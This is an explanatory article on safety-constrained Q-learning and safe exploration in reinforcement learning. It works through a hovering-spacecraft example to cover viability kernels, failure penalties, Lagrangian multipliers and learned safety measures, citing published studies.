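# Safety-Constrained Q-Learning: Learning What Is Safe in Order to Fail Less During Training

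## What is a failure during training, and when can it no longer be avoided?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and gradually learns to prefer actions that score well. Such agents have reached superhuman level at Go, but most of the field's successes come from simulators, where a mistake does no damage. A legged robot that practises on a real floor can fall over and break. An agent that learned to run a power grid by experiment could damage the grid before it had learned anything useful.

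Safety-constrained Q-learning is a family of methods for such settings. The agent learns the usual estimate of how much reward an action will bring, along with an estimate of how safe the action is. It uses the safety estimate to rule out actions while it is still learning. To understand what the safety estimate must capture, we first need to know how ordinary Q-learning works, and then exactly when an accident becomes inevitable.

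### Learning by trial and error

A state is the agent's situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state and a reward, a number that scores the outcome. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spaceship hovering above the ground, under gravity that grows stronger near the ground. The table adapts this example and adds a reward of 1 for falling, which saves fuel, and 0 for firing the thrusters. Heights are numbered from 1, the highest, to 5, where the craft has crashed. Each cell gives the next height.

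| Height | Fall (reward 1) | Low thrust (reward 0) | High thrust (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 (crashed) | flight over | flight over | flight over |

The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The name *task Q-function* distinguishes it from some safety estimates that have a similar form. An agent that knew the task Q-function exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

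Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up the Q-function from single steps. The agent keeps a table of guesses. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and it is 0 if the flight has ended. The expression in parentheses is the gap between the old guess and a better-informed one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update. Suppose all guesses start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The craft falls from height 1 to height 2 and earns a reward of 1, so Q(1, fall) rises to 0.5. It then fires high thrust and returns to height 1. This earns no reward, but the best guess at height 1 is now 0.5, so Q(2, high thrust) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. High thrust gains value because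 it leads to a height where reward is available.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether another action was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. Sutton and Barto (2018) state in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that Q-learning arrives at the correct values provided that the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action and the step size meets some technical conditions. For the craft, these pairs include falling from height 3 and all three actions at height 4, so the guarantee holds only if the agent crashes during training.

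### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

A failure during training is an entry into a forbidden state while the agent is still learning. A designer can ask that the agent fail rarely during training, or that the trained policy be safe. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls the first aim safe exploration and the second safe deployment, and notes that methods for safe deployment may violate their constraints during training.

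For the craft, the two aims differ greatly. With γ = 0.9, the best plan from height 1 is to fall to height 2, climb back with high thrust, and repeat. This earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, while falling straight to the ground earns only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44. Given enough steps, Q-learning finds the better plan, and the final policy never crashes when run from height 1 without exploration.

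At the start of training all Q-values are equal, and an agent that breaks ties by chance picks actions at random. Let T₁ to T₄ be the average number of steps to a crash from each height. The table gives T₄ = 1 and T₃ = 1 + (2T₄ + T₃)/3, with similar equations for the upper heights, and the solution is T₃ = 2.5, T₂ = 8.5 and T₁ = 11.5. An untrained agent therefore crashes after 11.5 steps on average. Crashes continue even after the Q-function is exactly right, as long as the agent keeps exploring. With ε = 0.1 the craft still crashes about once in 63 steps. One time in thirty it falls from height 2 by chance. At height 3 it then favors falling again, because the correct Q-value of falling (1.9) is higher than that of hovering (1.71). This happens because the reward includes no penalty for crashing, which designers usually try to fix by adding one. Ten thousand such steps contain roughly 160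 crashes, although the same agent would not crash if tested without exploration.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the same gap with an agent that must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so its random actions sometimes make the agent fall. Sarsa, a related algorithm whose values take the random actions into account, learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during learning. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up with the same optimal path. Sutton and Barto plot rewards from the first episode, so their results include the early falls.

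Larger experiments show the same pattern. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward under a speed limit. Every step above the speed limit adds one point, and a policy counts as safe if it stays below 25 points per episode. The researchers trained agents with four methods for 500 million steps. All four methods met the 25-point limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 points on average over training. FOCOPS, the only method that stayed within the limit throughout, barely learned the task, so its record is little evidence that it can learn safely. The agents started from scratch, so the figures don't leave out violations from an earlier phase. Speeding in a simulator is a mild failure, but a table of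 final scores would not have shown it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a simulated car that had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a popular relative of Q-learning, with no protection except that a collision ended the episode. The total number of collisions rose, then levelled off as the policy improved. The count starts at the first step of task training, and the paper mentions no earlier training for this baseline.

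For this reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting three numbers for every method: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. Progress on the third has been slower. Much research already delivered policies that were safe after training when Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, still called safety during training an open problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that methods that train under constraints generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning.

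### Safe exploration as a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known statement of the safe exploration problem. It listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning and sorted them by where things go wrong. Some accidents happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Safe exploration is a problem even when the objective is right, because the agent does harm before it knows enough to avoid it. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

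Epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid situations where failure is inevitable. Exploration that follows a coherent plan over many steps could be worse than taking random actions. For example, a random agent controlling the craft from height 1 lasts 11.5 steps on average, while one that explores by falling steadily lasts four.

A hard-coded rule is often enough to prevent failures. A learning helicopter, for instance, can switch to a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. They doubt that anyone could write such rules for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, which can fail in too many ways to list. One alternative they suggest is to let the agent explore freely as long as a trusted policy could still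 rescue it. The helicopter could then dive towards the ground as long as it could pull out in time. To apply this rule, one has to know the last moment at which pulling out still works.

### States that are already lost

The definitions come from viability theory, which studies how a system can stay within given bounds forever. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, and the designer chooses them. For a walking robot, Heim and colleagues suggest using all the states from which the robot can no longer move its centre of mass. For the craft, the failure set is {5}.

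*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) stresses that keeping the system out of the failure set at each step is not enough. Some states, called unviable, have not failed yet, but every course of action from them ends in failure. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. More exactly, it is the largest set V of states outside the failure set such that every state in V has at least one action that keeps the system in V. The viable set consists of the state-action pairs whose next state lies in V.

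Since V appears in its own definition, we find it by elimination. We start with every height at which the craft has not crashed, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and repeatedly remove any height that has no action keeping the craft inside the set. At height 4 all three actions lead to 5, so we remove 4. In the remaining set, high thrust keeps the craft at height 3, and low thrust keeps it at height 1 or 2. We therefore remove no more heights, and the viability kernel V is {1, 2, 3}.

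The viable pairs follow directly. All three actions are viable at height 1, because they lead to 2, 1 and 1. All three are viable at height 2, because they lead to 3, 2 and 1. At height 3 only high thrust is. That makes seven viable pairs out of the twelve that the craft can try before it crashes. (How many viable actions a state offers is also the basis of the safety measure that Heim and colleagues go on to define.)

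At height 4, gravity is stronger than even high thrust, so none of the craft's three actions changes where it ends up, even though the craft is intact and its thrusters work. The decisive mistake came one step earlier, at height 3, and may have been choosing low thrust instead of high, which can look fairly careful.

Viability does not require that the agent can undo its moves. Some researchers define safety as reversibility, but Ray and colleagues object that this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The fall from height 2 to height 3 is irreversible, but it does not make a crash unavoidable, because the craft can hover at height 3 forever. Hovering is then its only safe action, however, and it earns nothing.

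If a designer forbids only the actions that cause an immediate crash, the ban covers just the three pairs at height 4. At height 3 the agent may still fall or use low thrust, and when it reaches height 4, every action is forbidden and it crashes anyway. Starting from height 1, an agent exploring at random lasts 11.5 steps on average, with or without the ban. If it instead chooses at random from the seven viable pairs, it never crashes.

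An agent that learns only which actions crash at once has the same defect. It correctly marks all three actions at height 4 as bad, but this doesn't help because every choice there leads to a crash, and it learns nothing about height 3. Looking further ahead helps, and two steps are enough for the craft. Heim and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic system, a run through unviable states lasts at most as many steps as there are unviable states. If there are n such states, checking every sequence of actions n + 1 steps ahead would catch every fatal move. At the start of training, however, an agent doesn't have n or the table it would need to look ahead.

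The lost region can also extend far above the ground. Heim and colleagues simulate a continuous version of the craft, tuned to make the unviable part large. Its position s increases downwards, with the ground at s = 2, and the craft sinks at a speed of 0.1 + tanh(0.75 s) minus its thrust, which cannot exceed 0.5. Full thrust balances gravity at s ≈ 0.56. Below that point the craft sinks even at full thrust, so a crash is unavoidable in about seventy per cent of the range from s = 0 to the ground.

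The definition is stricter when an action's outcome is random. Oh and colleagues, who call the kernel a maximal controlled-invariant safe set, count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is in that set. Suppose high thrust at height 3 failed once in a thousand tries and let the craft slip to 4. Height 3 would then have no safe action, so the kernel would shrink to {1, 2}. The viable pairs would drop from seven to five, losing high thrust at height 3 and falling from height 2. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance should rule out an action depends on how bad a failure would be.

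### Limits on expected cost

Much of the literature instead sets a limit on the average harm. A Markov decision process is a problem made of states, actions, transitions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit d and a cost for each step, for example 1 whenever the craft enters height 5 and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

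With d = 0.1 and no discounting, the craft is allowed to crash on one flight in ten. Discounting the costs loosens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a flight that is certain to crash on its twenty-third action has a discounted cost of 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which is still within the limit. Oh and colleagues object that this framework can permit rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero when the harm is serious, because any positive d builds an arbitrary amount of acceptable risk into the problem. When costs are never negative, a limit of zero means that failure has probability zero.

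Even then, the limit applies only to the policy that solves the problem. Ray and colleagues propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration, but concede that it does not by itself describe how to explore within the limits. A designer could set d = 0 for the craft and obtain the policy that moves harmlessly between heights 1 and 2, even if the craft crashed hundreds of times during training.

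## Is it enough to penalise failures?

So far, the craft loses nothing in a crash except the rewards it could still have earned. The usual remedy is a failure penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives on entering the failure set. This needs no new algorithm, because Q-learning handles a penalty like any other reward. Designers mostly choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Massiani and colleagues asked when a penalty is more than a rule of thumb, and their answer is the best argument for using one.

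### How large must the penalty be?

In their penalised problem, the agent maximises

G − p · ρ

where G is the discounted sum of the task rewards, p is the penalty and ρ is the discounted risk. In a deterministic system, ρ is γᵗ if the agent fails after t steps and 0 if it never fails. Massiani and colleagues look for values of p that make the best policy safe without making it worse at the task than any other safe policy.

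With γ = 0.8 and no penalty, the craft earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 by falling from height 2 to the ground. Climbing back to height 1 and alternating between the two heights earns 0.8/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.22. The fully trained craft therefore crashes, because crashing has the higher return.

A craft that starts falling at height 2 hits the ground three steps later, so a penalty of p for crashing lowers its return by 0.8³p = 0.512p. Crashing deliberately stops being the better choice once 2.44 − 0.512p drops below 2.22, at p ≈ 0.43. At height 3, where hovering gives no reward, falling gives a return of 1.8 − 0.64p, which stays positive until p ≈ 2.81.

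| Penalty | Best plan from height 1 or 2 | Best plan from height 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.43 | fall to the ground | fall to the ground |
| 0.43 to 2.81 | alternate between 1 and 2 | fall to the ground |
| above 2.81 | alternate between 1 and 2 | hover |

A designer who tested the trained craft only from height 1 would see no difference between penalties of 1 and 3.

Massiani and colleagues turn this comparison into a general condition. Leaving the viability kernel must be worth less than staying in it, even when the best way of leaving competes with the worst way of staying:

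r_out + γ · V_out < r_in + γ · V_in

Here r_out is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the kernel, and V_out is the highest penalised value of any state outside it. r_in is the lowest reward for a viable action, and V_in is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent behaves safely. For the craft, the condition is 1 + 0.8 · (1 − 0.8p) < 0, which again gives p > 2.81.

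A larger penalty lowers the left side and leaves the right side alone. For this to work, failure must follow within a bounded time. Massiani and colleagues assume that from every state outside the kernel the agent fails within T steps, whatever it does. Otherwise the agent could put off the failure for so long that discounting shrank the penalty to almost nothing. Under this assumption, every penalty above the following value is sufficient:

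p* = [ R · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_in ] / γᵀ

R is the highest reward available in any state outside the kernel. The craft has T = 1, because it crashes one step after reaching height 4. Its rewards run from 0 to 1, and its worst safe value is 0, at height 3. The formula gives (1.8 + 1.25)/0.8 ≈ 3.81, exactly 1 more than the craft's threshold, because it allows for one more reward in the crashed state, which the craft never receives. With γ = 0.5, the exact threshold is 6 and the formula gives 7.

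Above the threshold, the size of the penalty doesn't change the best policy. The craft's values at heights 1, 2 and 3 stay at 2.78, 2.22 and 0 whether the penalty is 3 or 3,000, because the best policy never incurs it. Only the value of height 4 keeps falling as the penalty grows. In theory, a designer who doesn't know the exact threshold can therefore choose a very large penalty.

### Why short-sighted agents need huge penalties

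The agent receives the penalty only when it fails, after it has chosen the fatal action. If it fails T steps later, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ when the agent evaluates that action. The designer has to divide the penalty by γᵀ to compensate, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

If the craft had many more unviable heights and could delay its crash for ten steps after leaving the kernel, with the other quantities unchanged, the formula would give about 13 for γ = 0.99, 54 for γ = 0.8 and 4,095 for γ = 0.5.

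*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty slightly differently, with the agent receiving a penalty C at every step after it fails. If the agent can collect at most r_max per step for H steps before failing, and at least r_min per step by staying safe, the penalty is sufficient when C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. For a craft that leaves height 3, H = 2, so C must exceed 0.5625. At γ = 0.8, the discounted sum of this penalty over all later steps is 0.5625/0.2 ≈ 2.81, the exact threshold found above.

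Lengthening an agent's time horizon doesn't always reduce the penalty it needs. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per second while falling off the near edge. If the fall lasts one second and the walk from the near edge to the far end takes five, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 59 for a time horizon of 0.2 seconds and 4.4 for one second. The minimum rises to 5.4 at ten seconds, because a longer horizon gives more weight to the points lost while walking.

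The task reward can affect the required penalty just as much. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty is enough. Designers often prefer a reward that gives more guidance. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded the satellite for being near the target at any speed, it could earn reward in states where failure was already unavoidable, and the required penalty rose to 111. When they subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, some safe states became unattractive and the required penalty was 136.

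They also suggest penalising the earliest unviable state that the designer can identify. If the craft were penalised at height 4 instead of on the ground, a penalty of 2.25 would be enough, instead of 2.81. But the designer would need to know that failure is already unavoidable at height 4.

### Penalties cannot set a small risk

All of this applies when the permitted risk is zero. If the designer accepts some failures, as in a constrained Markov decision process with a positive risk limit, a penalty is a poor way to control how many. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions. One is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted reward and discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so the best permitted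 choice is θ = 0.1.

With a penalty p, the agent instead maximises 0.1θ · (1 − 0.1p). The best choice is θ = 1, which means certain failure, if p is below 10, and θ = 0 if p is above 10. The expression is zero for every θ when p is exactly 10, so the agent may settle on 0.1 or any other value, including 1. The best policy under a positive risk limit generally has to randomise in the right proportion, and a penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one proportion to another.

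The same difficulty could arise in systems with random disturbances, where there may be no perfectly safe state. Massiani and colleagues prove their results for deterministic systems and expect them to extend to noisy ones as long as some states remain safe under every disturbance. If no states do, they expect penalties to make the learned policy worse at its task.

### Crashes on the way to the best policy

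The theorem describes the policy at the end of learning. Massiani and colleagues state that they "do not focus on learning safely", and their result does not limit the number of failures during training. A Q-learning agent learns about a penalty by receiving it. If all its guesses start at 0, the craft must crash at least three times, once with each action at height 4, before the best guess at that height turns negative and height 3 starts to look dangerous.

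Random exploration also keeps causing crashes, even under a sufficient penalty. With γ = 0.8, a penalty above 2.81 and ε = 0.1, the craft learns to hover at height 3, but a random action there is fatal two times in three, so its chance of a fatal action is 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.067 per step. It cannot climb from height 3, so it stays there until a random action destroys it, on average 16 steps after it arrives.

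Over a whole flight from height 1, the larger penalty reduces crashes only modestly. With a penalty of 1, the craft still dives if it slips to height 3, so it crashes about once in 63 steps, as it did earlier with γ = 0.9 and no penalty. With a penalty of 3, it hovers at height 3 instead and crashes about once in 77 steps. Over ten thousand steps, this is roughly 130 crashes instead of 160. A penalty of three million would give the same figure, because the random choices don't depend on the Q-values.

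The result is worse with γ = 0.5. The craft then discounts future rewards so heavily that, even under a sufficient penalty, it takes its two rewards immediately, falling to height 3 and hovering there indefinitely. This is safe if the craft makes no errors, but with ε = 0.1 it crashes about once every 18 steps, while an untrained craft acting at random lasts 11.5 steps on average.

The size of the penalty still affects what Sarsa learns, because Sarsa takes its own random actions into account. With γ = 0.8, its best plan is to alternate between heights 1 and 2 until the penalty reaches about 280. Above that, it hovers at height 1, where it crashes about once in 916 steps and earns almost nothing. The larger penalty makes the agent safer by making it give up the task, but a craft that left the fatal actions out of its random choices could keep alternating without ever crashing.

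### When the penalty is too large

In a table, the value of height 4 can fall to any level without changing the others. Large problems need a neural network to estimate the values, and a network that changes its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. With a penalty of 1,000, the value of height 4 is about −799, while the values of heights 1 and 2 differ by only 0.56. If the network added just one per cent of that −799 to its estimate for height 2, the estimate would be about −6 instead of 2.22, and the craft would stay at height 1. A small relative error at height 4 would also outweigh every difference that matters for the task when the network is fitted to all the values together.

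Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or make the problem numerically badly behaved, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They write that it is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of a badly chosen penalty in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. On a quarter of the agent's moves, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. They trained Q-learning agents with ε = 0.1 and penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended up in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The failure rates are for the policies after learning, so they exclude failures during training.

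They also derived a sufficient penalty for undiscounted tasks that end at a goal or a failure. It is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, multiplied by D/C. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For example, with rewards from −0.1 to 1, D = 20 and C = 1, the penalty is 22. If randomness halves C, the penalty doubles to 44.

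Since an agent rarely knows D and C, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the formula with a running estimate. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the gap between them as its penalty. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, its failure rate and total number of failures were far lower than those of three standard methods, two of which use explicit cost limits. It also earned less reward. Their paper mentions no training before these counts began. With this estimate, the designer doesn't have to search for a good penalty, but the agent still learns from collisions.

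### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods also adjust the penalty while the agent learns. They start from the constrained problem of the previous section, with a limit d on the expected cost. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a number called the multiplier. After each batch of experience, the algorithm compares the measured cost c with the limit:

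λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − d))

The step size η determines how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls once the agent stays within it. The method is popular partly because it takes little extra code. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, adds a multiplier to PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy directly in small steps.

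The craft example shows why the multiplier λ tends to oscillate. Suppose each flight starts at height 1 and ends after a fixed number of steps unless the craft crashes first. Suppose also that d is one crash in ten flights, η is 0.1, and the craft finds the best plan for the current λ before every flight. Then λ rises by 0.09 after a crash and falls by 0.01 after a safe flight. With γ = 0.8, the best plan is to crash whenever λ is below about 0.43.

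The first five flights all end in crashes, which raise λ to 0.45. Three safe flights lower it to 0.42, and the craft crashes again. It then repeats a cycle of nine safe flights and one deliberate crash indefinitely. The average matches the limit exactly, as it would in the two-action example if an agent failed for certain one time in ten. With d = 0 the multiplier cannot fall, and in this idealised case the deliberate crashes stop after the first five.

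Real agents also need time to adapt to a new multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy breaks its constraints if λ reacts too slowly. It credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with a remedy from control engineering, in which the multiplier also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that push the cost up or down, so that the update can compensate for them. The earlier rules are special cases of this one. The paper's experiments were all in simulation.

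A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, and some newer methods learn a separate multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning these multipliers with a network makes the oscillation worse. The network can also assign large multipliers to safe states near a hazard. For the craft, that could mean penalising the hover at height 3, its only safe action there. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network, but it describes instability as a widely recognised problem even for methods with one multiplier.

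Researchers tested many of these methods on Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot crosses a plane to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Massiani and colleagues cite its results as evidence that penalties work in practice, since penalty methods found useful policies within the limits and did better than CPO, an algorithm designed for constrained problems. Safety Gym is now mostly of historical interest. Ji and colleagues released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023, and the CRAX tasks from the previous section are newer still.

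### Penalties against a learned restriction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) compared fixed penalties, a Lagrangian method and a learned safety estimate on the same task. An agent drives through a simulated city to a fixed goal. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving, discounted so that longer routes earn less, and nothing otherwise. In half the episodes, school is in session and pedestrians block the shortest route. Hitting a pedestrian ends the episode. The larger map contains a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step, so braking late can fail.

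The agents choose among four options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. The researchers tried six penalties and trained five agents with each on both maps. The table shows the average discounted return at the end of training and the average number of violations per run.

| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
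|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 139.9 | 0.72 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 144.4 | 0.69 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 146.9 | 0.68 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 139.4 | 0.70 | 104.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 146.7 | 0.70 | 94.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 144.5 | 0.68 | 98.6 |

On the small map, a ninefold increase in the penalty reduced violations by only 16 per cent. On the large map, no penalised agent learned to reach the goal, although agents with the same options and no penalty did so consistently. Even without a penalty, the best policy on the large map avoids violations, because a violation ends the episode and forfeits the reward for arriving. Adding a penalty should therefore not change the best policy, so the failure must come from the learning process. A successful drive takes around 100 steps, and the agent probably receives many penalties before it first reaches the goal, which would teach it to stop exploring.

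The Lagrangian method had a similar trade-off on the large map. With a cost limit of zero and a slow multiplier, agents reached a return of 0.61 and committed 817 violations. A multiplier that reacted fifteen times as fast cut violations to 206, but the return fell to zero. The main comparison used a setting with a return of 0.60 and 773 violations.

The paper's own method learns the probability that the agent can complete an option without a violation. It multiplies the policy's probability for each option by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy splits evenly between two options with estimated safety of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent will pick the safer one nine times out of ten. When the agent learned the estimate along with the task, it solved the large map with 83 per cent fewer violations than the Lagrangian method. That is about 130 violations, compared with the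 773 above, and close to the count for the penalised agents that never reached the goal. On the small map it had 79 per cent fewer violations than the best fixed penalty.

A second version, which learned its safety estimate before training on the task, made 99 per cent fewer violations on the small map than either rival method. Ascari and colleagues don't say whether they counted the violations made while learning that estimate, so the first version gives the fairer comparison.

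Both versions also had help that the penalised agents lacked. The researchers gave them correct rules and noise-free sensors for judging whether the next move was safe, so they had to learn only the consequences further ahead. Another agent, which used the same rules to check single moves but had no learned estimate, provides a partial control. On the small map, the version that learned during training had 75 per cent fewer violations than this agent, although some of the gain may come from choosing whole stretches of road instead of single moves.

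## How can an agent measure the room it has left to stay safe?

Ascari and colleagues learn a safety estimate that is a probability, while Heim and colleagues count the actions in a state that keep the agent inside the viability kernel. A craft with three such actions has room for a careless choice that a craft with only one lacks.

Earlier work on safe learning often relied on a safety function that a designer chose, such as the temperature of an engine or the slope of the ground ahead of a rover. Such a function is only a rough sign of approaching failure, and designers tend to make it stricter than necessary. The safety measure, by contrast, follows from the system's dynamics once the designer has defined the failure set, and the agent can learn it without a model of those dynamics.

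### Counting viable actions

The measure of a state, Λ(s), is the number of viable actions in it. The measure of a state-action pair, Λ_Q(s, a), is the measure of the state the action leads to. For the craft, both follow from the table of moves.

| Height | Λ (viable actions) | Λ_Q of falling | Λ_Q of low thrust | Λ_Q of high thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
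| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe level set contains all the pairs whose measure is above some level λ. At λ = 0, it contains the seven pairs with a positive entry, which make up the viable set. An agent that has Λ_Q therefore also has the viable set, and it can recover Λ by counting the positive entries in each row.

At λ = 2, five pairs remain: all three actions at height 1 and the two thrusts at height 2. Falling from height 2 is viable but excluded, because it leaves the craft only one safe action. The same five pairs remained viable when high thrust at height 3 failed once in a thousand tries. Raising λ can therefore prepare the agent for disturbances without a model of them.

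In general, an agent can be sure of maintaining such a level indefinitely only for λ = 0, although Heim and colleagues write that it can maintain any level. The craft can maintain any level because it can hover at height 1 or 2. But suppose the thrusters were so weak at height 2 that all three actions led to height 3. Height 2 would still have a measure of 3, since height 3 is viable, but the next move would reduce the measure to 1 whatever the craft did. To find a level the agent can maintain, one would have to repeat the elimination that produced the viability kernel, this time removing every state with no action that stays inside the level set.

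When actions are continuous, the measure is the size of the range of viable actions. In the continuous version of the craft, where s increases towards the ground, the agent chooses a new thrust once per second. Up to about s = 0.2, every thrust from 0 to the maximum of 0.5 is viable, so the measure is 0.5. It falls to about 0.36 at s = 0.3 and 0.22 at s = 0.4. An agent that had learned only the values at 0.3 and 0.4 could draw a straight line through them to where the measure reaches zero, and correctly place the border of the viability kernel at about s = 0.56 without ever having crossed it. If it had recorded only that both positions were viable, it would have had no warning that the border was near.

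### How zeros spread backwards from a crash

The agent doesn't know the viable set at the start, so it has to work with estimates. After each move it replaces its estimate for the pair it has just tried:

Λ_Q(s, a) ← 0 if the move ended in failure, and otherwise the current estimate of Λ(s′)

The agent estimates Λ(s′) by counting the actions in s′ whose own estimates are above 0. As in Q-learning, it updates one estimate using another. But the update rule has no reward or discount factor, so a zero has the same effect however many steps back it propagates, whereas a failure penalty shrinks with every step between the fatal action and the crash.

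Suppose all twelve of the craft's estimates start at 3. The craft falls from height 3 to height 4 and then to the ground, so it records a 0 for falling at height 4. Low and high thrust still look viable there, and the craft has to crash once with each before the estimate for height 4 drops to 0. It can't learn anything final about height 3 until then. It records a 0 the next time it falls from height 3 and another the next time it uses low thrust there, but each move takes it to height 4, where it crashes again. The craft therefore needs at least five crashes to learn the correct table. It could avoid the last two if it stored its moves and reapplied the rule to them after the third crash.

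Heim and colleagues prove that this works for any finite, deterministic system. If the agent keeps sampling all state-action pairs at random, its estimate for every pair outside the viable set converges to 0. The proof orders the unviable states by the longest run possible from each before failure. These runs are finite because an agent that could return to an unviable state could repeat the loop forever and never fail. Where the longest run is one step, every action fails immediately, so trying each action once sets all the estimates to 0. States with a longest run of two steps can lead only to failure or to states whose estimates are already 0, so their estimates become 0 next. The zeros spread backwards until they reach the actions that leave the viability kernel.

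The theorem covers only the pairs that should be 0. For the others, the estimates have to start at or above their true values. If they all started at 0, every successful move would lead to a state with an estimated measure of 0, and the table would never change. Even one wrong zero can persist. If high thrust at height 3 starts at 0, and the craft correctly learns that the other two actions there are fatal, height 3 appears to have no viable action. When the craft then tries high thrust and stays at height 3, it records another 0, so it never learns that it could hover there indefinitely.

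Both conditions are a problem in practice, because an agent can't sample forever and will crash often if it assumes every untested action is safe. Heim and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives up the guarantee of convergence so that the agent crashes less.

### Optimistic about the measure, cautious about the next move

A table cannot hold a continuous range of positions and thrusts, so the algorithm estimates Λ_Q with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from limited samples. For each point, it gives a mean, which is the best estimate, and a variance, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Points near a sample get similar values and low variance, while points far from all samples revert to a prior estimate and have high variance. Parameters called length scales set how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance.

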